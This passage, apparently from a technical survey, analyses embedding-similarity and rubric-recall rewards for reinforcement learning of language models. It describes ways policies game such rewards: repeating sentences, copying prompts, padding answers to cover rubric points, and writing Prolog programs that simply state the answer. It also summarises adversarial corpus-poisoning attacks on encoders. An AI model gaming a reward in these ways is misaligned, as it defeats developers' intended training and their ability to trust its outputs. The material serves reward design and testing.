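In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of nearly this kind. They converted English sentences to AMR graphs, changed one element, and turned the graphs back into text. Then they checked whether an encoder placed the original or the altered sentence closer to a translation of the original. Because the translation is in another language, neither English sentence can score higher by sharing its wording. They tested 14 encoders of up to about 600 million parameters on more than 275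 languages.

Negation was the easiest change to detect on all three datasets. The encoders had more trouble when a change swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced a word with a broader one ("penguin" with "bird"). No encoder detected any of these changes perfectly. The negation result supports Frias's finding that embeddings carry information about negation, even if it has little effect on cosine similarity.

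Average accuracy fell by 15.4% from single sentences to paragraphs on one dataset and by 16.0% on another, although each altered paragraph differed from its original in only one sentence. A score that passes on short sentences may therefore fail on the 300-word answers the policy will write. Accuracy was also lower for languages with less text in a standard pretraining corpus (rank correlation 0.77 on one dataset), which matters for rewards in languages such as Tibetan.

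Encoders have even more trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers, one in which Alice owns 20% and one in which she owns 5%. On average, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and older, smaller designs averaged 51%. The best encoder, NV-Embed-v2, reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8, but no encoder got above 53% on four-digit whole numbers.

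This task is harder than what a reward requires. The encoder has to capture that 20 is more than 15, whereas a reward only has to give a lower score when the output has 5% and the reference has 20%. So the 54% does not mean that a reward would fail to penalize a changed number. A reward can be tested by changing the numbers in good answers and comparing the drop in score with the drop from harmless rewording. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on how a number is written, so the test should use the number formats that occur in the task the model will be trained on.

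### Repetition and copied prompts

With mean pooling, writing an answer twice leaves the average of its token vectors almost unchanged, so the cosine barely moves and the padding is free. Repeating only the best part can raise the score. Suppose an output has two sentences of equal length with embeddings at right angles, a good one whose cosine with the reference is 0.8 and a poor one whose cosine is 0.2. Averaged together they score

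$$\frac{0.8+0.2}{\sqrt{2}}=0.71,$$

and if the policy writes the good sentence twice,

$$\frac{2\times0.8+0.2}{\sqrt{5}}=0.80 .$$

This assumes that each sentence's embedding is independent of its neighbors, which isn't true of real encoders, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Developers can measure it by taking real samples from the policy, repeating one sentence at a time and counting how often the score goes up. The same test also detects the gain from repetition under BERTScore's greedy matching, which has a different cause.

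Copying the prompt is an easy trick for any policy, because the prompt is in its input. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that adding copies of the query to a toxic statement raised its cosine similarity with that query from about zero to 0.6 on MiniLM and aMPNet. With Arctic, the padded statement ranked in the top ten of 8.8 million passages for 90% of the queries.

Their target was the query itself, so the figures apply directly to rewards that compare an output with a question or search query. A copied prompt should score lower against a reference answer, but how much lower depends on how far the references restate the question, as exam explanations and customer-service replies often do. If the bare prompt scores near the policy's weaker answers, some of those answers will score lower than the prompt.

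### Letting the score choose

Hand-written tests only find the faults that someone thought to look for. A stronger test is to read the highest-scoring outputs from a large pool of real ones. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) did this with COMET, the trained translation metric, in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. In a comparison of translation metrics a year earlier, COMET had usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers, so it appeared to handle numbers well.

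Researchers sampled 100 translations of each sentence between German and English. They scored each translation with COMET, using each of the samples in turn as the reference, and kept the one with the highest average score. Many of the chosen translations contained wrong numbers and names. One gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band. In translations chosen with BLEU, 4.4% of numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version.

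To find out why, they made small changes to correct translations and measured the drop in COMET's score. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average and changing a name by 0.068, but changing an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. Substituting an unrelated sentence lowered it by more than 1.2. All the drops were larger when the references were human translations instead of samples, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number. In a pool of samples, a translation with the wrong year and smooth wording can therefore score higher than one with the right year and an awkward noun. The earlier test missed this because it never compared a wrong number with another kind of error.

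They then retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples in which a number or name was wrong and the target score was lower. With the heaviest penalty, the retrained metric chose correct numbers more often than before but still less often than BLEU, and it remained weak at detecting changes to a single digit. They suspected that COMET's encoder had learned nearly the same representation for different numbers during pretraining. Three years later, Deng and colleagues reported results on newer encoders that are consistent with this, though neither paper establishes the cause.

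Developers can test a reward by drawing a hundred outputs per prompt from the untrained policy, keeping the one that scores highest against the reference, and comparing the kept outputs with randomly chosen ones on a held-out measure. If the kept outputs are less factually accurate or longer, training will probably have the same effect, since it reinforces the same outputs. The test takes a hundred samples per prompt and some reading, far less than a failed training run takes.

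### Adversarial search as the worst case

A harder test is to search for the highest-scoring text directly, using the encoder's own gradients to choose the words. The results are mostly gibberish, but they show how high a text can score without being similar in meaning. When Ben-Tov and Sharif appended optimized text to a toxic statement, the resulting passage ranked first among 8.8 million passages for every query they tested, on all nine of their main encoders. On three newer encoders, two of them built from large language models, the planted passage reached the top ten every time.

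Finding one text that ranks highly for many queries is much harder. When the queries covered many subjects, a single optimized passage reached the top ten for none of them, and even a hundred passages together did so for only 5 to 20% of queries on most encoders. When all the queries concerned one topic, such as Harry Potter, ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine encoders. A training set for one task is closer to the single-topic case. A reward is also an easier target than a search engine, because an output only has to beat the average of a handful of samples from the same policy, rather than millions of passages.

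Encoders differed widely in how easy they were to attack. Among those that use cosine similarity, encoders with a higher baseline similarity between unrelated texts tended to be more vulnerable, with E5 easier to attack than MiniLM. This is expected geometrically, because one text can more easily be close to many others when their embeddings are tightly clustered. But the correlation comes from only a few encoders, which also differ in other ways.

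Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, found even larger differences between encoders with an older search method. One passage reached the top 20 for about 80% of unseen questions on Contriever, 1% on ANCE and none on DPR. These encoders rank by dot product, which grows with the length of an embedding. On another dataset, the embeddings of passages optimized for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, against 1.69 for normal passages. Cosine similarity ignores length, so longer embeddings don't raise the score. This is a good reason to prefer it to the dot product in a reward.

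In tests, a passage optimized for one encoder almost never worked on another, with most success rates at exactly 0%. Scoring outputs with a second encoder that is kept out of the reward should therefore reveal when a policy exploits a quirk of the first. This check is less likely to reveal a policy that exploits a weakness both encoders share, such as weak sensitivity to numbers.

### What a policy can reach

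A policy under a KL penalty may never produce text like this. The policy that maximizes average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so if output $a$ earns $\Delta$ more reward than output $b$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For a cosine reward that runs from 0 to 1, $\Delta$ is at most 1. With $\beta=0.04$, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is at most $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion.

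That factor of 70 billion is small compared with how improbable the optimized text is. The usual measure is perplexity. At a perplexity of 6,000, a language model gives each token a probability of about one in 6,000 on average. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) reports average perplexities between about 6,000 and 59,000 for text from the older search method. Fifty tokens at a perplexity of 6,000 have a probability of about $10^{-189}$. Fifty tokens of ordinary prose, at a perplexity of 10, have a probability of $10^{-50}$, which is about $10^{139}$ times higher.

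The paper's own method produced nonsense text with an average perplexity between 159 and 522. The text's embedding was still close to that of a chosen document, and the text also fooled other encoders more often. At a perplexity of 160, a fifty-token text has a probability of about $10^{-110}$, which is still far too low for it to turn up by sampling.

In practice the limit is looser. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, and when that is 0.01, the penalty counts for a hundred times less against the same gain in cosine. With $\beta=0.00005$, Plashchinsky's starting value, the formula allows almost anything. The policy is then protected by learning only from outputs it has sampled. The search methods follow the encoder's gradients directly to a strange text, whereas a policy has to sample each intermediate step by chance and earn more reward there.

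Neither barrier does much to prevent ordinary-looking faults. A bland introduction, a repeated sentence and a copied prompt are all fairly probable under the starting model, so the policy will sample them early and the penalty for making them common is small. A short odd ending is also possible, because three tokens at one in a thousand each make an output a billion times less probable, which is within the factor of 70 billion. The simple tests in the first table are therefore a better guide than the adversarial results to what a policy will do.

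Passing those tests doesn't prove a score safe. COMET passed a test on swapped numbers but then selected outputs with wrong numbers from a pool of a hundred samples. Training repeats this kind of selection thousands of times, on outputs already shaped by earlier selections. Test texts also reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. Frias tried to repair the failing software check by adding word overlap, and the revised check had a balanced accuracy of 75% on the project's own test texts but 53% on texts from a separate writing session. A policy's outputs will drift at least that far from the test texts during training, so developers need to repeat the tests on samples from the run.

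## Instruction tuning: turning closeness to a reference answer into a reward

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model to carry out requests. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce reference answers word by word. Training runs with a similarity-based reward have produced explanations and headlines that language-model judges prefer. But they have also produced worse translations than supervised fine-tuning on the same data, and they have not made the programs that models write more correct overall.

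Developers must first decide how to turn the cosine into a reward, and published designs differ a lot. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) trained a small model to solve school mathematics problems by writing programs in the logic language Prolog. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to caption photographs, answer geometry questions and report on chest X-rays. The table compares these designs with those of Pappone and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Plashchinsky. All use GRPO except Plashchinsky's, which uses PPO.

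| Study | Task | Policy | Encoder | Treatment of the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pappone and colleagues | Explaining exam answers in Italian | A Llama model, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B | Subtract the similarity to an average text, multiply by 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tibetan–Chinese translation, Tibetan headlines | Qwen3-4B | CINO, adapted on Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs | Zero up to a threshold, rescaled above it |
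| Plashchinsky | Five short tasks | GPT-2, 124 or 774 million parameters | Numberbatch word vectors or text-embedding-3-large | Raise to the fourth power |
| Yan and colleagues | Captions, geometry, X-ray reports | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Sentence-BERT | Mix with two other scores, then give +1 or −1 |
| Mellgren and colleagues | Prolog programs | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Add the overlap in names, with a floor of 0.5 |

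### How GRPO treats small differences

Suppose four answers to one prompt have cosine similarities of 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.81 to the reference. Their mean is 0.83 and their standard deviation is 0.0158. The answer at 0.85 gets the advantage

$$\frac{0.85-0.83}{0.0158}=1.26,$$

and the answers at 0.82, 0.84 and 0.81 get −0.63, 0.63 and −1.26. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove that the squared advantages in a group of a given size always add up to the same total, however close together the rewards are, unless they are all equal. In practice, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes, the software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. At 0.0001, the value Li and colleagues use, the constant would change the advantages above by less than 1%.

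A spread of 0.04 may well be noise. The scores of Frias's faithful rewrites varied three times as much without any change in meaning, though those texts were short and the scores came from a different encoder.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help. The next table gives the advantages of the same four answers under different rules.

| Rule for a cosine $s$ | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
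| $s$ itself | −0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 | −1.26 |
| $(s-0.5)/0.5$ | −0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 | −1.26 |
| $s^4$ | −0.65 | 0.61 | 1.28 | −1.25 |
| 0 up to 0.83, then $(s-0.83)/0.17$ | −0.90 | 0.30 | 1.51 | −0.90 |
| +1 above 0.83, otherwise −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 above 0.80, otherwise −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5 has no effect, because both steps cancel. Clipping does change the result. With a threshold of 0.83, the answers at 0.82 and 0.81 earn the same reward, so the policy no longer learns to prefer one to the other. A single cutoff at 0.80 removes the training signal because all four answers pass.

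The fourth power hardly matters here, because the curve is almost straight over such a narrow range. It has a larger effect in groups with widely spread scores. For answers scoring 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, it lowers the advantage of the 0.7 answer from 0.45 to about zero and raises that of the 0.9 answer from 1.34 to 1.63.

An alternative is to subtract the mean and skip the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a preference model as the reward. The trained policy's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 48.7% to 52.6% in one chatbot comparison, and its win rate on creative writing rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The change had little effect on mathematics, where the reward was exactly 0 or 1. The paper explains these results by treating each reward as true quality plus noise. When the answers in a group are about equally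 good, most of the spread in their rewards is noise, and the division amplifies that noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) makes a related formal argument, giving a lower bound on the error of a prompt's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) connects the same effect to gaming in image generation. With a reward model whose scores were tightly bunched, the images became badly oversaturated at around step 160 while the reward kept rising. This happened sooner than with a reward model whose scores were more spread out, although the two models presumably differed in other ways. Cosines bunch together in the same way, but none of these studies used the cosine to a reference text, so the size of the effect for similarity-based rewards is unknown.

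### Similarity next to other rewards

The scale of the cosine matters again when developers add other rewards to it, as Pappone and colleagues do. Once every output in a group has the right format, the format rewards are equal and cancel, leaving the similarity and correctness rewards.

Suppose only the 0.81 answer from the earlier four reaches the right final answer. The reward is four times the cosine, plus 1 for correctness, leaving out the subtracted term for simplicity. The wrong answers at 0.82, 0.84 and 0.85 then have advantages of −0.75, −0.54 and −0.44, and the right answer has 1.72, so correctness decides the outcome, as it should. If all four answers are right, however, the correctness reward also cancels, and the advantages again range from −1.26 to 1.26. Noise in the similarity score therefore has its greatest effect on prompts that the policy already answers consistently, and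 successful training makes such prompts more common.

Another way to combine rewards is to normalize each one within the group before averaging. *Semantic-First* (2026) does this for image generation, with equal weight on the cosine between image and prompt and a score for emotion. This avoids having to choose a multiplier, but a tiny spread in similarity counts as much as a large gap in the other reward. In the example with one right answer, the right answer would get an advantage of 0.23, less than the 0.34 for the wrong answer at 0.85.

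The term that Pappone and colleagues subtract can also change which answer scores highest. Suppose the answers at 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.81 have similarities of 0.70, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.68 to the average explanation. The differences are then 0.12, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.13, so the answer closest to the reference now scores lowest.

Their policy was trained on textbooks and on exam questions with tutors' explanations, and then for 1,000 steps with GRPO. Three language models then compared pairs of explanations without being told which policy had produced each one. The results were used to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

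| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| GRPO with similarity | 1554.4 |
| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507.1 |
| Textbooks only | 1503.8 |
| Textbooks, then supervised fine-tuning | 1484.7 |
| GRPO with a language-model judge as the reward | 1480.6 |
| Baseline model | 1466.8 |

Similarity's 47-point lead over ROUGE-L corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons, and its 88-point lead over the baseline to about 62%, so the preference is real but moderate. Final answers were about equally accurate with all three rewards: 0.581 with similarity and 0.580 with either ROUGE-L or the language-model judge, against 0.465 for the baseline. This makes sense because all three runs also rewarded the right answer directly. The paper reports no gaming, but it has no human ratings, which could have revealed gaming that the judges missed.

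### Does similarity to reference code make programs more correct?

The Prolog study answers this most directly, because a computer can run the programs. Mellgren and colleagues first trained with rewards for the correct result, Prolog syntax and format. Then they trained again with a further reward,

$$R=\max(0.5,\ \cos+p),$$

where $\cos$ is the similarity between the output and the reference program, and $p$ is the share of the reference's predicate names (the names of its facts and rules) that also occur in the output. They repeated both runs with four different instructions to the model and measured the percentage of correct results on 375 problems. In one test the model had a single attempt per problem. In the other it had up to 20 attempts and stopped at the first program that returned a number.

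| Instructions | One attempt, without → with similarity | Up to 20 attempts, without → with similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 77.9 → 80.3 | 85.3 → 84.5 |
| Fixed layout for the code | 85.3 → 73.6 | 89.9 → 84.5 |
| Every number as a named fact | 34.4 → 33.1 | 66.9 → 73.6 |
| Check the reasoning first | 74.4 → 79.7 | 88.5 → 88.3 |

On average, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.7% with one attempt and stayed at 82.7% with up to 20, so there is no sign of general benefit or harm. Differences of two or three points are well within the sampling error for 375 problems. The drop of 11.7 points and the gain of 6.7 are harder to attribute to sampling error, but each comes from a single training run and might not recur in another.

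The weights may be part of the reason. A program that returned the right number earned 2 points for correctness, but one that returned a wrong number still earned 1. Suppose a wrong program has a cosine of 0.9 and uses all the reference's names. It earns 1 + 1.9 = 2.9. A right program with a cosine of 0.5 and none of those names earns 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the policy would learn to prefer the wrong program. A later version of the reward lowered the weight of similarity from 0.35 to 0.10 during training and raised that of correctness from 0.15 to 0.45, but it changed so much else that little can be learned about the weights from its results.

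Mellgren and colleagues found reward hacking, but in the run without similarity. Given the fixed-layout instructions, that policy worked out the answer in ordinary language and then wrote a program that just stated it, such as one whose only rule was "C = 10". These programs passed the correctness check but defeated the purpose of using Prolog, which was to make the reasoning easy to audit.

Adding the similarity reward did not stop this. In single attempts, the paper's similarity score rose from 5.6 to 29.1, but the share of programs with at least one predicate of their own and one arithmetic constraint rose only from 1.1% to 3.2%. The programs resembled the references more closely, but few had this structure. In the later version, a direct reward for structure raised the share to 66.9%, and accuracy fell to 64.3%.

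### Thresholds and unfamiliar tasks

Zhang and colleagues wanted to teach a model Tibetan without damaging its Chinese. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples so that it could write passable Tibetan, then switched to GRPO with the reward

$$R=1.5\cdot\max\Big(0,\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big)+L,$$

where $s$ is the cosine, $\tau$ the threshold, and $L$ is 1 for an output in a single language and 0 for a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese.

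Because the two rewards are added, a high enough similarity can outweigh the language rule, which the paper calls a hard constraint. If $\tau$ is 0.56, about the average similarity after the first 5,000 examples, a mixed-language output makes up for the lost point once its cosine is 0.29 higher than that of an output that follows the rule and is above the threshold. Without rescaling, it would need to be 0.67 higher. The constant $1-\tau$ therefore does affect training here, by weakening the language rule.

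It is unclear how much the rule prevented gaming. The paper reports that policies trained without it often mixed the languages. With BLEU and similarity as rewards, removing the rule lowered the final similarity from 0.6175 to 0.2312, well below the 0.5593 at the start of training. If the policy had been exploiting the encoder, similarity should have gone up. Either something else went wrong in that run or the reported score treats mixed text differently from the reward. The results table has no run with similarity as the only reward, which would have settled the question.

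On translation, GRPO raised BLEU from 0.395 to 0.452 and similarity from 0.559 to 0.716. Supervised fine-tuning on all the same data did better, with a BLEU of 0.601 and a similarity of 0.828, even though GRPO was trained to increase similarity. A language-model judge preferred the fine-tuned model's translations 59.2% of the time and the GRPO model's 33.5%. For headlines, the judge preferred the GRPO model 51.2% of the time and the fine-tuned model 35.1%, though the fine-tuned model's headlines again had more words in common with the references. Exact imitation plausibly helps more with translation because a translation has to follow its source closely, whereas an article can have many good headlines.

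GRPO also preserved more of the model's Chinese reading ability. After translation training, the GRPO model averaged 46.97 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.82 for the fine-tuned model. After headline training, the gap was under one point. The reward may not be the reason for the difference, because fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times as high and made three passes over the data instead of one. But those settings may not explain it either, because both models had moved about equally far from the original on Chinese text, with an average KL divergence of 0.041 for GRPO and 0.040 for fine-tuning.

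Yan and colleagues use a stricter threshold. They combine the cosine $s$ with an entailment score $f$, from a model that judges whether two texts imply or contradict each other, and an entity score $e$, which measures whether they name the same things:

$$S=0.6\,s+0.28\,f+0.12\,e.$$

An answer gets a reward of +1 if $S$ is above the threshold and −1 otherwise. The threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during the first sixteenth of training and then stays there. If a contradiction of the reference gets $f=0$, its $S$ is at most 0.72, so it cannot pass once the threshold reaches 0.8. Cosine similarity alone would not rule this out, because a sentence and its negation can have a similarity of 0.96.

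This reward barely taught the model anything about X-rays. The score for single-word overlap with the reference reports rose from 0.1155 to 0.1182, and ROUGE-L rose from 0.1299 to 0.1311. Yan and colleagues blame the model's lack of medical knowledge, because GRPO gets no signal if every sampled report earns −1.

They solved this by giving the model the beginning of the reference report and asking it to write the rest. At first the model received the whole report and only had to end the text. They then shortened the given part to nothing over the same early phase. Together with extra weight for hard examples, this raised the word score on X-rays to 0.3342, close to the 0.3396 from full supervised fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on captions cut the model's score on a general test of image understanding from 2,333 to 735, while the new method lowered it only to 2,289.

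The paper doesn't mention gaming, but all its measures of task quality compare the output with references, mostly by shared words. A report that used the right phrases but missed a fracture could still score well. To use the method for medicine, a developer would need doctors to read the reports.

### A power of the cosine without GRPO

Plashchinsky uses $\max(0,s)^4$ as the reward, with answers from GPT-4o mini as references. This version of PPO subtracts an estimate of the expected reward but doesn't divide by the spread, so differences in reward keep the size that the curve gives them. Moving from a cosine of 0.90 to 0.91 adds about 26 times as much reward as moving from 0.30 to 0.31. Poor answers all get rewards close to zero, which makes it harder to learn the difference between them. On color mixing, the reward stayed low at first and then jumped, which would be consistent with this.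 But Plashchinsky used the same exponent in every run and so cannot show that the exponent was responsible.

The fourth power also makes the rewards lower than the cosines behind them. The sentiment policy's average reward of 0.4 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.80. The rewrites it had to produce, such as "I feel empty today" for "I feel excited about today", keep most of the words, so a sentence returned unchanged might already score quite well. The paper doesn't report that score.

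On exact sentence copying, the average reward settled between 0.6 and 0.8. The paper describes this as a robust copying strategy, but an exact copy earns 1, so many outputs must have contained mistakes. On naming a noun's category, the reward reached 0.35 to 0.5. Plashchinsky had a correctness check for every task, since the comparison runs used it as their reward, but doesn't report how often the similarity-trained policies passed it.

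### What the reference answer fixes

An output with the same embedding as the reference gets the highest possible score, even if the reference is wrong. For example, if GPT-4o mini's reference answer is a wrong antonym, the right antonym scores lower. Plashchinsky accepts that a policy trained this way will reproduce its parent model's systematic errors and cannot, on average, surpass the parent.

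Occasional errors in the references probably do limited harm, because the policy isn't given the references and can't predict from the prompt which ones are wrong. But the policy can learn a consistent error, such as an outdated dose that appears in the references for every question about a certain drug.

Mellgren and colleagues checked their reference programs by running them. In 15 of 7,473 problems, the program's output differed from the stored answer. The stored answer was wrong in 14 of these, and the program was wrong in one. Explanations and headlines can't be run, so someone who knows the subject has to read a sample of them.

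The policy also picks up the style of the references, to the extent that the encoder responds to wording. This was deliberate in the Prolog study, where matching names earned reward even though a program works just as well with other names. With exam explanations it happens unintentionally. For example, a tutor's habit of restating the question will earn reward if it brings the embeddings closer. Pappone and colleagues also made a choice about the policy's style when they removed very short explanations from their data before training.

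Trained models follow the reference answers less closely in length, because length barely affects a mean-pooled embedding. Controlling length separately can backfire. When Zhang and colleagues added a length reward to their translation run, quality did not improve and the score on the Chinese reading test fell by about 2 points.

Good answers that differ from the reference get lower rewards, sometimes much lower. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied a model that recommends films to people asking on Reddit, where several users had answered each request with different titles. The existing method, Rank-GRPO, scored a list of recommendations against one user's reply at a time. The choice of user accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In more than half of the comparisons, every list got the same score, so the model learned nothing from them. When the researchers gave credit for a title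 that any of the users had named, training reached Rank-GRPO's final score in 25 to 53% as many steps. Their reward counts matching titles rather than comparing embeddings. Cosine similarity would give partial credit for a similar film, so using one reference might do less harm, but good answers unlike the reference would still get lower rewards.

With embeddings, a developer who has several references must choose how to combine the scores. Averaging seems natural, but for references $v_1,\dots,v_k$ and an output $u$, all of length 1,

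$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}u\cdot v_j=u\cdot\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the references. The best output therefore points toward the middle of the references. Suppose two good answers have embeddings at right angles. An output identical to one of them averages 0.5, and an output halfway between them averages 0.71. A policy trained on that average would learn to write a compromise, even where the two answers recommend different treatments and a mixture of them makes no sense.

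Taking the highest of the similarities avoids this, since a match with either answer scores 1 and the compromise still scores 0.71. But one bad reference is then enough to reward a bad output. If one reference for each prompt is vague, a policy can earn a high reward by being vague every time. A trained metric such as PrefBERT, which Li, Chang and colleagues compared with other rewards, also depends on the quality of the reference, because it scores outputs against one.

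## Rubrics and lists of required points: how coverage is padded

Developers can also reward content without comparing the output with one complete reference answer. They write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and the output earns credit for each point it covers. Two answers with different wording and structure can both earn full marks. But most rubrics don't score the rest of the text, so a policy can gain by adding sentences until one happens to cover a missing point.

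In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer. It gives each item a weight and labels it essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). Pitfalls tend to be rare. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a count for RubricHub, a widely used training set, in which 90.2% of items describe something that should be present and 8.6% something that should be absent.

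### From matches to a score

Suppose the list has $K$ points and the output has $n$ sentences. A matcher decides which sentences cover which points, and two scores follow:

$$R=\frac{\text{points covered}}{K},\qquad P=\frac{\text{sentences that cover a point}}{n}.$$

Recall, $R$, is the share of the list that the output covers. Precision, $P$, is the share of the output that is on the list. $F_1$ combines the two as in BERTScore. The usual rubric reward is recall, with more weight on the important points.

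*CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) uses embeddings to match code reviews, which are comments on a proposed change to a program, against a list of points. A language model and code-checking tools produce the list, which contains claims and problems that a reviewer might raise. An encoder embeds each point and each sentence of the review, and a pair matches if its cosine similarity is above 0.7314. The resulting $F_1$ had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, the highest of the open-source metrics that the paper compared.

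CRScore evaluates finished reviews. Few if any published training rewards use embeddings to match text against a list of points. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) trains on embedding similarity, but it compares whole comments. Most rubric rewards use a language model to match points, sometimes after checks that need less compute. *RubricSearch* (2026) accepts exact matches first, then uses a scoring model, and uses a language model only when the scoring model's result is uncertain.

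The evidence on gaming therefore comes from other matchers, and it applies to embeddings only in part. Problems with counting carry over, because the formula for recall is the same whatever decides the matches, but problems with matching may not. For example, a cosine threshold might miss a point that the output only implies, which a language model can infer, and it can accept a sentence that contradicts the point, like the reversed instructions in Frias's audit.

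### Why recall rewards saying more

Suppose a prompt asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the list has four points: rest it, ice it, compress it and raise it.

| Answer | Sentences | Recall | Precision | $F_1$ | $F_1$ if each point counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the points, one sentence each | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| All four points, plus six sentences of other advice | 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
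| The same ten sentences, plus ten copies of the one about ice | 20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Recall ranks the ten-sentence answer above the three-sentence one even if its other advice is false. An extra sentence cannot remove a match, so it cannot lower recall. If each extra sentence has a 5% chance of covering the missing point, twenty of them have a 64% chance of covering it. GRPO then heavily rewards an answer that happens to cover the point. In a group of eight where seven answers have a recall of 0.75 and one has a recall of 1, the answer with full recall gets an advantage of 2.65.

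$F_1$ is higher for the short answer than for the ten-sentence one, but repeating the sentence about ice raises it again. Each copy counts as a match, so precision goes up, as it does with repeated tokens under BERTScore. CRScore's formula has the same weakness. The score in the last column avoids it by counting at most one matching sentence per point while still counting all twenty sentences in the length.

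*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule to compare an agent's failed attempt with a successful one. It scores matches with a cross-encoder, a model that reads both texts together. Retries and repeated observations produce many close matches without any progress, so each step of the successful attempt earns credit only once, and credit can only move forward through those steps.

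Ryu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a recall reward, using a language model as the matcher. Recall soon leveled off, but the answers kept getting longer and less precise. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time. Adding precision to the reward raised this to 68.0%, with about the same coverage and answers 2.6 times shorter.

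Their version of precision is stricter than the one above because a sentence counts only if it is both factually correct and necessary. To measure necessity, they give each point one unit of credit and divide it equally among the sentences that match it. In the twenty-sentence answer, each of the eleven sentences about ice gets 1/11. A language model sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. If that minimum were 0.5, none of the eleven would count and precision would be 3/20.

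The same threshold would reject a good explanation that spends three sentences on one point, since each sentence would get only a third of the credit. Judging which sentences are necessary is also the least reliable part of the method. The language models considered for grading agreed only moderately with stronger ones on this.

### Critiques that repeat themselves

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two chatbot replies, write a critique and choose the better reply. With only two choices, the model can often choose correctly even when its critique is poor, so they added a reward for agreeing with a human critique of the same replies. A language model, gpt-5-mini, extracted the main arguments from both critiques and matched them.

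Before training, they tested several ways of scoring agreement on 49 critiques that they had labeled as correct or incorrect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the matcher and all arguments included, recall classified 46 correctly and $F_1$ classified 42. But when they trained on recall, the policy learned to write too many criticisms, and the reward rose while benchmark results got worse. Testing on the 49 critiques had not revealed this problem, presumably because none of them came from a policy trained on recall.

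$F_1$ failed later in training. The policy repeated identical criticisms, so the critiques became extremely long, the agreement reward rose implausibly and the choices got worse. The matcher may have counted the copies as separate matches, since repetition would have earned nothing if it had merged them. Alternatively, the policy may have been exploiting a second trained model, which predicted the reward for prompts without a human critique. The paper gives no figures for either failure.

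To fix this, Wang and colleagues told gpt-5-mini to give zero to any critique that makes the same point several times, and otherwise to match each argument only once. The reward also limits padding by giving a fixed bonus for agreement, and only when $F_1$ passes 0.5 and the policy chooses the right reply. Covering more points after $F_1$ passes 0.5 gains nothing. The smaller model's overall benchmark score was 0.648 with the agreement reward, 0.616 without it, and 0.628 when wrong choices could also earn the bonus.

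### Emotion words that cost nothing

Merging repeated points can create a different loophole. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video clip. The matcher uses fixed groups of words to map both "happiness" and "joyful" to "happy". It then maps each word to a broader family on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups related emotions. The reward is the $F_1$ between the model's families and those of the human labels, averaged over five wheels.

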